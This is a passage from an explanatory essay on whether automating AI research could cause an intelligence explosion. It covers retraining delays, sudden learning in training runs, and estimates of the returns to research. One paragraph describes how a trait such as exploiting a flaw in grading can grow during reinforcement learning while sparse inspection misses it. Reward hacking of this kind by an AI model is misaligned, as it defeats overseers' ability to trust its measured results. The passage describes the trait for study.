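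The fastest loops also change the least. Ord expects an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold to make some gains and then run out of improvements, because the model inside stays the same. But a fast loop that is too weak to sustain growth by itself can still contribute to it, as the prompt neutrons did.

Suppose that a software loop returns 0.9 of any lead after three months, and a chip loop returns another 0.2 after three years. The total is 1.1, so leads grow, but they take almost five years to double because growth depends on the slow loop. If the software loop returned 1.1 by itself, leads would double in under two years. A modest improvement in AI software research could therefore change the pace abruptly, as happens in a reactor when k passes 1.0065. Forethought expects the most sudden explosion if better software is enough by itself, and a more gradual one if progress also needs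 better chips or new factories. It adds that AI might shorten each of these delays as the explosion progresses.

### Does retraining set a floor?

The most disputed delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model. If developers have to train every generation from scratch, each pass through the software loop might take at least that long. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that retraining would slow acceleration but not prevent it.

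The argument is that labs can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, a lab can train an equally good model in half the time. Forethought's central estimate is that AI software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the speed of the whole loop, the lab must also halve its training time, which takes a sixth doubling. The growth exponent then falls from 1.2 to about 1.17, and the growth model takes 20% longer to reach its singularity. The delay is proportionally larger for faster explosions. If one doubling was enough before, the lab now needs two, so the exponent falls from 2 to 1.5 and the time to the singularity doubles.

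This assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training still takes 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table gives the months until growth in the model becomes infinite.

| Doublings before the pace of research doubles | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
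|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Here retraining makes the explosion take 2 to 3.5 times as long. This differs from the 20% figure mostly because of the length of training runs at the start, so the effect of retraining depends on how gradually AI takes over research.

Labs would have a reason to shorten their runs even if speed weren't their aim. Suppose training efficiency doubles every month and a lab must settle on its methods before a run begins. A run that starts now and lasts three months delivers three months of training at today's efficiency. If the lab instead waits two months and trains for one, its methods are four times as efficient, so it gets the equivalent of four months. The best run length is about 1.44 times the doubling time of efficiency, or roughly six weeks in this case, so faster progress favors shorter runs.

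Training time can't shrink forever. Each update to a model starts from the result of the previous one, so beyond some point more chips won't make training finish sooner. Forethought acknowledges that its argument depends on splitting the work among enough chips. Its model of a sudden start also assumes continuous training instead of separate rounds, so it includes no minimum training time. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that no further effort can reduce, which would end the period of singular growth. The two positions are compatible, since acceleration could continue for years before then.

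The remaining disagreement is about improvements that need no retraining. Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and cheaper ways to run a model, can take effect almost at once. Forethought thinks large gains of this kind could allow a very fast takeoff even if training stayed slow. Ord's doubt about the scaffold applies here too, because these methods work on a model whose basic training is already complete. Experiments could show how much more an existing model can do with better tools and fine-tuning, which would help settle whether the software loop takes days or months.

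## Sudden learning inside a single training run

A training run contains its own feedback loop, and each cycle may take only seconds. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in thousands of small steps. What the network has already learned affects how much it improves with the next step, so an ability can stay near zero for most of a run and then appear quickly.

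### Two layers that strengthen each other

The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, making larger adjustments to the weights that affect the error more, and repeats.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out what this does to a very simple network with two layers. The network is linear, which means that doubling the input doubles the output. Under suitable conditions it learns each feature of the data independently, where a feature might be the link between having wings and being able to fly. Let s be the true strength of that link, a the feature's weight in the first layer and b its weight in the second. The network multiplies the input by a and then by b, so the strength it has learned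 is ab, and its error is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent then gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab),

with time measured in units that depend on the step size. Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other. While b is close to zero, changing a has almost no effect on the output, so gradient descent barely moves a, and the same holds the other way round.

Write u for the learned strength ab. By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, so a² and b² are both u and

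du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is a logistic curve with its ceiling at s. A network with one layer has a single weight w and follows dw/dt = s − w, so w grows fastest at the start. The table compares u and w for s = 1, with u starting at one millionth, as in Saxe and colleagues' simulations, and w starting at zero.

| Time | Learned with one layer | Learned with two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 0.0007% |
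| 4 | 98% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 99% | 2% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 14% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 90% |

At time 5, the two-layer network's error is still 96% of its starting value, but by time 8 it has fallen to 1%. If u started ten times smaller, the plateau would last about 1.15 units longer and the rise would be just as steep.

During the plateau, u grows almost exponentially, as any logistic curve does at first. With three layers, the same algebra gives hyperbolic early growth, at a rate proportional to u^(4/3), and the exponent approaches 2 as the number of layers rises. In every case, growth slows to a stop as u approaches s, because the factor s − u goes to zero.

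A feature with half the strength takes about twice as long to learn, so a network with several features learns them one after another, with plateaus in between. Saxe and colleagues found that their formula was a reasonable approximation to simulations of linear networks that started from small random weights. It was also a reasonable approximation to a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warned that this result probably depends on the problem.

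Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, show similar plateaus. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained mostly small transformers on algorithmic tasks. While performance was flat, the models had often learned part of the solution, but their output was repetitive. Their attention, which determines the parts of the input a transformer draws on, was slowly improving before performance did. Altering the attention directly changed the length of the plateau, which is better evidence that attention helps cause the plateau than the early improvement alone. The researchers also found the repetition early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of full language models.

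### When success supplies the signal

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Consider a single skill that succeeds with probability q and earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose q is the logistic function of an internal score z, so that its slope is q(1 − q), as it was for the party guests. Plain policy gradient, the simplest training method, moves z in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. The expected reward is q itself, so dz/dt = q(1 − q), and

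dq/dt = q(1 − q) × dz/dt = q²(1 − q)².

A low q slows learning in two ways. First, the model learns only from successful attempts, which are one in a hundred when q = 1%. Second, a given change in the score changes q less when q is low. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives a similar formula for a language model choosing its next token (a word or part of one). When the chosen token's probability is small, one update changes it by an amount roughly proportional to that probability.

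If the model instead trains on correct answers that someone else supplies, it can learn at every step, so the first factor of q disappears, leaving dq/dt = q(1 − q)². The table gives the time each method needs with the same step size.

| Rise in success rate | Learning from its own successes | Learning from supplied answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 | 2.3 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 | 2.5 |
| 10% to 50% | 13 | 3.1 |
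| 50% to 90% | 13 | 10 |
| 90% to 99% | 95 | 92 |

Each success provides a training signal that makes further success more likely. The success rate at first grows in proportion to its own square, so early growth is hyperbolic, and the wait for the rise is roughly 1/q, where q is the starting success rate. A skill that starts out ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as long to appear, whereas in the two-layer network a tenfold weaker start delayed the rise by only 1.15 units of time. If q is exactly zero, the skill never appears.

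*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) shows the plateau in a policy with three possible outcomes: success, a fallback and an error. If success is unlikely at the start, plain policy gradient can get stuck with the model almost always falling back or almost always making an error. The paper's alternative objective keeps the learning signal from vanishing there, so the plateau is partly a product of the training method. In the paper's simulations, probability moves first from error to fallback and only later to success.

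The same feedback magnifies small differences between behaviours. Suppose a model has two equally good ways of solving a problem and begins by using one in 1% of attempts and the other in 0.5%. When the first reaches 10%, the second is still below 1%, so a twofold lead has grown to more than tenfold. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post on how a model's starting point affects its later training, calls this "rich-get-richer dynamics".

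The same derivation applies to behaviours that are not skills. If a trait appears in a share x of attempts and raises the average reward by Δ, then dx/dt = Δx²(1 − x)². A trait that adds 0.1 to the reward takes 950 units of time to go from 1% to 10% of attempts, and then 133 to reach half. The trait could be a bad one, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading. Someone who inspected 20 attempts while the trait was at 1% would have an 82% chance of seeing no sign of it.

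In practice, nobody knows Δ in advance, and many traits change at once. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to identify which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

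The equation for q treats a skill in isolation, but developers usually train on easy and hard tasks together. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small transformer that must apply a series of operations in the right order and earns a reward only if the final result is correct. It can already perform each operation but has to learn which one comes next. At the start, its results on long tasks are no better than guesses, and the learning signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Training that supplies the correct intermediate results avoids this problem.

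Short tasks can help a model learn longer ones. Suppose every step succeeds with the same probability and a model solves 90% of ten-step tasks. It will then solve 81% of twenty-step tasks, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from, but only about 0.003% of thousand-step tasks. As its success on ten-step tasks rises slightly, from 95.5% to 99.3%, its success on thousand-step tasks jumps from 1% to 50%.

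Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for their transformer. If the tasks at each level of difficulty are only a few times longer than those at the level before, the model progresses fairly smoothly from one level to the next. If the gaps are large, success on the next level stays near zero for a long time while practice on shorter tasks continues to sharpen the model's attention. Once success on that level passes 1%, it reaches 99% comparatively fast. They saw the same contrast when they trained models to multiply numbers of various lengths. Models trained on a full range of lengths improved steadily, while performance on the harder problems stayed flat until a late jump, or throughout training, when the lengths were few and widely spaced.

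Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a language model something it couldn't do at all. They invented a programming language for a puzzle game about sorting robots by their coloured tapes, so the language couldn't have been in the model's training data. In one family of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts any tape containing a given colour sequence. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved none of these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

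Training with a reward only for complete solutions made no progress. The researchers used GRPO, a relative of plain policy gradient that compares several attempts at the same problem. Its usual form also divides by the spread of the rewards, which lowers the growth exponent in the simple equation from 2 to 1.5 and shortens the climb from 1% to 10% to about 14 units. But when every attempt fails, all the rewards are the same, so GRPO has no differences to learn from.

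Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed. This soon stopped helping, but by then the model's attempts occasionally succeeded, so they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose to nearly 100%. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, so the plateau lasted about 350,000 attempts. At a success rate of one in 10,000, the model would solve a puzzle only about once every 13 steps, whereas at 1% it would solve about seven of the 48 puzzles at least once in each step.

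The researchers' attempts to shorten the plateau offer some evidence that the jump came from feedback rather than from one lucky discovery. When they saved successful solutions and showed them to the model again during training, the jump came earlier. This can help only if there are successes to save, so the model must have been finding some during the plateau but learning too little from them. Reusing solutions also made the later rise slower.

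Not every plateau ends. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. Results also depended on which easier tasks the model practised. Practice on pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete mastery of the colour-sequence family, but practice on equally difficult puzzles that treated colours as binary digits didn't. The easier tasks apparently have to build related skills, so choosing them by difficulty scores alone isn't enough.

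### Many jumps, one smooth curve

The overall error of a large language model usually falls so smoothly that developers can predict it from the amount of training, even if individual abilities appear suddenly. A simple explanation is that the model learns a great many things at different times. Suppose it has 10,000 facts to learn, each in a single jump, and that the number still unlearned after t thousand steps is 10,000/√t. That leaves 10,000 facts after one thousand steps, 5,000 after four thousand and 2,500 after sixteen thousand. Each jump changes the average error by only a ten-thousandth of its starting value, so the plotted curve looks smooth. Averaging the frog eggs together hid their individual switches in the same way.

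Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for these jumps in more than 110 training runs of models with up to 6 billion parameters (weights). They tracked the model's error on individual tokens in particular contexts. The error typically stayed high, fell over a short part of training and then levelled off. When they repeated a run with different random choices, the same token's error fell at about the same time, so the drops weren't just noise. Many tokens had early drops and progressively fewer had later ones, with a long tail.

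They then tried to rebuild the smooth overall curve from the individual drops. Adding up good fits to every token's error is bound to give roughly the right total, so this match proves little. In a more informative test, they replaced each token's drop with one standard shape and kept only its timing. The result still closely matched the rate at which the overall error fell, so the timing of the drops accounts for most of the curve's shape.

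Wang and colleagues also used the timings to change a model's training data. They gave it more text containing tokens it was due to learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and less text that had few of those tokens. Its error on separate test text fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. This suggests that the timings reflect something real about learning, but it doesn't establish that positive feedback causes each drop. A rare example arriving late in training, for instance, could cause a sudden drop.

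Even the error on a single token can be an average of several changes, because one example may depend on several concepts that the model learns at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) divides the error further, by direction in the space of the model's weights, and finds breakthroughs that are not visible in the combined curve.

Averaging hides jumps only if they happen at different times. Sun and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of six kinds of bouncing-ball simulation problems. The overall success rate stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around step 200. All six kinds probably required code that handles collisions correctly, so learning to write it could let the model solve several kinds at once. A smooth average in the past is therefore weak evidence that a future skill will arrive gradually, particularly if many tasks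 depend on that skill. Some apparent jumps come from the scoring rule rather than from learning.

### Why the growth stops

Each of these loops stops once the model has learned the skill. In the two-layer network, growth ends as u approaches s, because there is no error left to correct. In reinforcement learning, the factor (1 − q)² shrinks as failures become rare, and the success rate takes as long to go from 90% to 99% as from 1% to 10%. Hyperbolic growth at the start of such a curve is not evidence of a singularity, since the success rate can't exceed 100%.

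Learning a series of skills doesn't have to accelerate either. In Huang and colleagues' analysis of widely spaced tasks, the plateaus before each level have lengths of the same order of magnitude, and progress ends at the hardest level in the training set. The model gets better at its tasks, but the training method and the chips stay the same, so a training step takes no less time at 99% success than at 1%.

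A takeoff would need a feedback loop that extends beyond the training run. For example, if a model suddenly became good at finding errors in training code, its developers could build the next model faster. However abruptly the skill appeared, that would be a single gain in their productivity. It would lead to self-sustaining acceleration only if each such gain produced further gains at least as large.

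## The AI research loop and its threshold

Most of the debate about takeoff concerns a loop in which AI does research that improves AI software, and the better software makes the next model a better researcher. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave the question its current form in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask whether, if AI could do all the research needed to build better AI, progress would keep accelerating even if the stock of chips never grew. Software here means everything except the hardware, including the network's structure, the training method, the data, and the tools around the finished model. Eth and Davidson hold the stock of chips fixed to isolate the part of the loop that doesn't have to wait for factories, though they don't expect companies to stop buying chips.

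### Once around the loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many copies of an AI a company could run if the AI did research as well as a human expert. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as a day's work, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models, and it includes chips that now serve customers.

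This workforce then improves the software. Some improvements reduce the compute needed to run a model. If each copy needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so the workforce doubles. Other improvements reduce the compute needed for training, and the company can use what it saves to train a more capable model. It is much harder to estimate how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency also doubles the effective workforce, though they admit this is questionable. More copies can't always make up for a lack of ability. Even an unlimited supply of copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent page, would do little for AI research.

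Software has been improving fast enough to make the loop worth studying. Forethought cites an estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. The cost of running models of equal quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but some of that drop came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about 6 months for the efficiency of both training and running models. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips could run a hundred times as many automated researchers after a little over three years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much, according to Chan and colleagues.

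### The threshold

The usual equation for research comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to model growth in a whole economy:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ.

Here A is software quality and E is the effective amount of research labour. Researchers usually measure A by efficiency. If this year's methods match last year's performance with a third of the computing, A has tripled.

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 41% faster.

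The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ/A^β. If β is 1 and the staff stays the same, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles. If β is 0, past progress doesn't make further progress harder.

In most fields, E grows only when people hire more researchers. Agriculture, computer hardware and drug development have all needed more and more of them to keep up the same rate of progress. But when AI does the research, E grows with A. If the two are proportional, so that E = kA, then

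dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ.

This is the equation dA/dt = kA^p again, with a growth exponent of p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if p is above 1, so λ must be larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Burtsev's threshold has the same form when there is no delay in the loop.

Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. When software quality doubles, the workforce doubles too, which makes progress 1.74 times as fast. But further improvements are harder to find, which divides that speed by 1.41, so the growth rate rises by 23%. If β is 1 instead, the growth rate falls by 13% with each doubling.

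So full automation doesn't guarantee the explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. If β is larger than λ, AI that does all of its own research still improves at a falling percentage rate, as in Roth's model with diminishing returns.

That could take a very long time to matter, however. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, so that r is 0.83, and automation suddenly multiplies research labour by 100. Progress immediately becomes ten times as fast. Each doubling of software quality then slows it by about 7%, so software must double 33 times before progress returns to its old pace, by which point it would be nearly ten billion times as efficient, if physics allowed that. So r determines whether the pace would keep rising after full automation, but a value below 1 doesn't rule out a period of extremely fast progress.

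### Estimating r from past progress

Fortunately, researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. When software improves at a steady percentage rate, the boost from additional labour must exactly cancel the drag from harder ideas. In symbols, λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software quality. It follows that

r = growth rate of software quality/growth rate of research labour.

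If software quality doubles three times while research labour doubles twice, r is 1.5.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this idea to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. They used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research labour, and measured progress using estimates of how fast algorithms had become more efficient. They had only an average rate of progress for each field, not a year-by-year record, so they began with a wide range of possible values for λ and β and gave more weight to those that fitted the data.

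The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so r could easily be below 1 in either.

The method came from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*. Their best data were for computer chess, where ratings record in detail how strong the program Stockfish has become. Their estimate for chess was 0.825, below the threshold. For linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, the 90% interval was 0.25 to 3.10, so the true value could be on either side of the threshold. The interval for programs that solve logic problems was 1.28 to 6.90, entirely above it. Erdil and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive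 to the range of values the researcher starts with.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using research inputs at a single company, OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Computing made up roughly two thirds of research costs, so they gave it two thirds of the weight. The efficiency of language models was growing about threefold a year. Dividing that growth rate by the weighted growth rate of computing and staff gives an r of about 0.96, half the estimate for language models based on counting papers.

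The two methods measure different inputs. OpenAI's budget has grown much faster than the research field as a whole, but OpenAI also uses ideas from outside. Modern language models, for example, rely on "residual connections", shortcuts between layers that owe much to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill think that including university research would lower the growth rate of inputs and raise r. But outside ideas may matter less than you would expect from their number, because nobody knows whether they will work in the largest models until a rich company tries them. The company figure also includes computing power as an input, although a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without additional computing power.

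### From 4.5 months to a few weeks

Chan and colleagues used the estimates based on paper counts to calculate how fast progress might accelerate. The averages over the three fields were λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so p is 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of progress in training efficiency.

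| Doubling of software quality | Length (months) | Total time (months) | Pace afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11 times |

After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. Software would by then be around 360 times as efficient, a gain that would take a little over three years without any acceleration.

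With the same numbers, the singularity comes at 19 months, less than two months after the pace reaches ten times its starting value. So the model must stop describing reality very soon after the moment Chan and colleagues calculate, if it hasn't already. The date of the tenfold pace depends directly on the length of the first doubling. If that doubling took 8 months, as in the older estimate for language models, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 30 months.

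The calculation starts from the present pace, so it leaves out the jump that might come when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand human ones. That jump would bring the date forward. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to train models and any shortage of computing power for experiments, both of which would push the date back.

The value of λ is a more serious problem. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas most economists would expect it to be less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to separate λ from β, but hope their ratio is still reasonably accurate.

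That would be good enough for the threshold, which depends only on the ratio, but the speed of acceleration depends on the difference, λ − β. In the table, r stays at Chan and colleagues' average of 1.39 while λ varies.

| λ | β | Length of each doubling, compared with the previous one | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 |
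| 0.5 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 |

All three rows describe a software intelligence explosion with the same r, but the last takes more than two years longer than the first to reach a tenfold pace. People who agree on r could therefore still disagree about whether governments would have time to respond.

Some evidence suggests that λ is low when today's AI systems do the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People's results kept improving for longer, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each additional 1% of speed. The agents' results come from a single run on a single task, and better models might find improvements that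 these agents missed. Still, they suggest that a million copies of the same AI may achieve much less than a million times what one copy does, because the copies tend to find the same easy improvements.

### Reasons to doubt the estimates

Most of the evidence about r comes from years in which companies were also buying far more chips. Some software improvements work well only in large models. The transformer's gains over older designs, for example, are large with plenty of computing power but fairly small with little. Estimates based on past progress may therefore attribute to research some improvements that were possible only because the supply of chips was growing. For this reason, Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower than the historical estimates if that supply stops growing.

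Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most cover only a model's initial training and leave out progress in fine-tuning and in the tools that let a model search, run code and check its own work. They also count a better researcher as some number of ordinary ones. In some kinds of research, one brilliant scientist may do what no number of mediocre ones could. If this is also true of AI, improving the model could expand effective labour by more than E = kA allows.

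Measuring research effort by counting papers could bias the estimate of r in either direction. A narrow definition of the field leaves out people whose ideas contributed to progress, and a broad one includes people whose work did not. If the number of people doing relevant work outside the chosen field grew more slowly than the number inside it, the count overstates the growth of research effort and the estimate of r is too low. If it grew faster, the estimate is too high.

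Another limitation is that the data describe the cost of training a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends most directly on the cost of running one. Nobody knows whether research effort has brought similar returns in reducing the two costs.

Finally, the equation may not hold when the research workforce grows extremely fast. Economists have tested it on research fields that grow by a few percent a year, whereas here the workforce might grow a hundredfold in a few years or less. Taken literally, the equation allows infinite software progress in five minutes, given enough researchers. In reality, some problems can only be solved after others, and experiments take time no matter how many researchers there are. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative equation in which the current quality of software limits what extra researchers can achieve at once, but its parameters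 are even harder to estimate.

These doubts don't cancel out, and we have no good reason to assume that the true value is near the middle of the published range. The central estimates make a software intelligence explosion plausible, but the threshold is well within the range of uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill conclude that new experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover, would help more than further statistical work on old data.

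### Adding chips and the wider economy

A software loop below the threshold can still contribute to acceleration, as in the earlier example with a slower chip loop. Better chips let the same budget run more AI researchers, and a larger economy pays for more chips, more factories to make them and more research.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues combined these loops in one model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In the model, research in each sector can make research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. They found that growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

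To state this condition exactly, we need a number for each pair of sectors. Suppose that making software 1% better makes it improve 0.8% faster in absolute terms. Then 0.8 is the software sector's growth exponent, p, and the sector can't sustain acceleration by itself. Suppose that the same number for chips is 0.6. The sectors also affect each other, so suppose that 1% better chips make software improve 0.3% faster, and 1% better software makes chips improve 0.4% faster.

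Two such sectors accelerate together if the product of the effects between them is larger than the product of their shortfalls from 1. Software falls short by 0.2 and chips by 0.4, which gives 0.08, while the effects between the sectors multiply to 0.12. The two sectors therefore accelerate together, although neither would alone, and their combined growth exponent is about 1.06. With more sectors, the numbers go in a square matrix, whose dominant eigenvalue serves as p for the whole system. Growth is explosive if this eigenvalue is above 1.

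The closer software is to the threshold, the smaller the effects between software and chips need to be to cross it. If software's own exponent were 0.95 and that of chips only 0.5, an effect of 0.16 from chips to software and the same from software to chips would be enough.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the model became infinite within six years. That timing depends on parameters as uncertain as r, but the explosion in the model didn't require AI to take over most of the economy first. They also found that tasks AI can't yet do need not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough.

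The economic loop can operate within a single company. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips to train a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is already happening, and that it requires no improvement in software. So far, though, AI companies have funded most of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue. The loop therefore depends for now on what investors expect AI to earn, and it could weaken if they lost confidence, even while the technology improved.

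### How much must each new model help?

Chan and colleagues assume in their calculation that effective research labour doubles whenever software quality doubles. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with something companies could measure. They ask when progress would reach "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would accelerate even if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing. Chan and colleagues regard this as necessary for a software intelligence explosion.

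If effective research labour grows as A^s, where s is a new exponent, then p = 1 + λs − β and the threshold becomes

r × s > 1.

Chan and colleagues' version is the special case where s = 1. To estimate s, Cunningham and colleagues split it into the effect of better software on a model's capabilities and the effect of those capabilities on research productivity.

They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past models, tripling training compute has gone with a rise of about 7 points, and they assume that tripling software efficiency has the same effect. They set r to 1 because software efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments have all roughly tripled each year. To reach the threshold, a 7-point rise in capability must therefore triple the effective amount of research, which is about 15% per point (compounded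 continuously).

One point is a small step, the amount by which Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, outscores Opus 4.7. If replacing the older model with the newer one made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the company would be at the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared this figure with the recent record. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers' work at all. In a later survey about another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

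The table shows what other speed-ups over those 16 points would imply. The last two columns give r × s, first with r = 1 and then with r set to the central estimate for language models based on the count of papers.

| Research speed-up over 16 points | Gain per point | r × s if r = 1 | r × s if r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.07 |
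| 12 times | about 15% | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from the staff's own estimates, and a broader survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Labour is also only one input to research, so an engineer who works four times as fast doesn't make the company's research four times as productive. But a higher r could make up for much of the shortfall. With r at 1.9, even the fourfold figure would put the loop slightly above the threshold.

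An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose all of the fourfold gain came during the last eight points. The gain per point would then be about 17% for recent models, which is above the threshold. With a twofold gain, it would be about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could do useful research. Their result is therefore better evidence that AI progress was below the threshold on average between early 2025 and spring 2026 than that progress is below the threshold now.

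In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, two members of the team say the purpose of the work is to learn whether to expect capabilities to accelerate after five years of rapid growth. They call the calibration "very loose", and METR's researchers say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues think the same evidence shows that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

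An acceleration might not extend to everything AI does. The loop depends only on abilities useful for AI research, such as writing fast code and choosing good experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" capabilities and distinguish them from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Software research gives quick, clear feedback, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. Progress in medicine or management may depend on data that arrive slowly from the outside world. AI could then improve faster and faster at making AI more efficient while its usefulness to most businesses grew at an ordinary pace. The gap might close suddenly if the narrow research led to, for instance, a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

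## What could weaken the loop: compute, unautomated tasks and limits to progress

A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it, usually by training a model, which takes chips. The equation behind r leaves out chips because its only input is research labour. If the stock of chips stays fixed while the number of AI researchers multiplies, each researcher gets a smaller share, and most may have to wait for someone else's experiment to finish.

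### Can more thinking replace more chips?

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, ε is 2. Economists often combine two inputs in a formula that keeps ε constant. With equal weight on chips (C) and research labour (L), it is

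effective research = (½C^((ε−1)/ε) + ½L^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1)),

which becomes √(CL) when ε is 1. The table shows how far extra labour goes when C stays at 1.

| Research labour | ε near 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |
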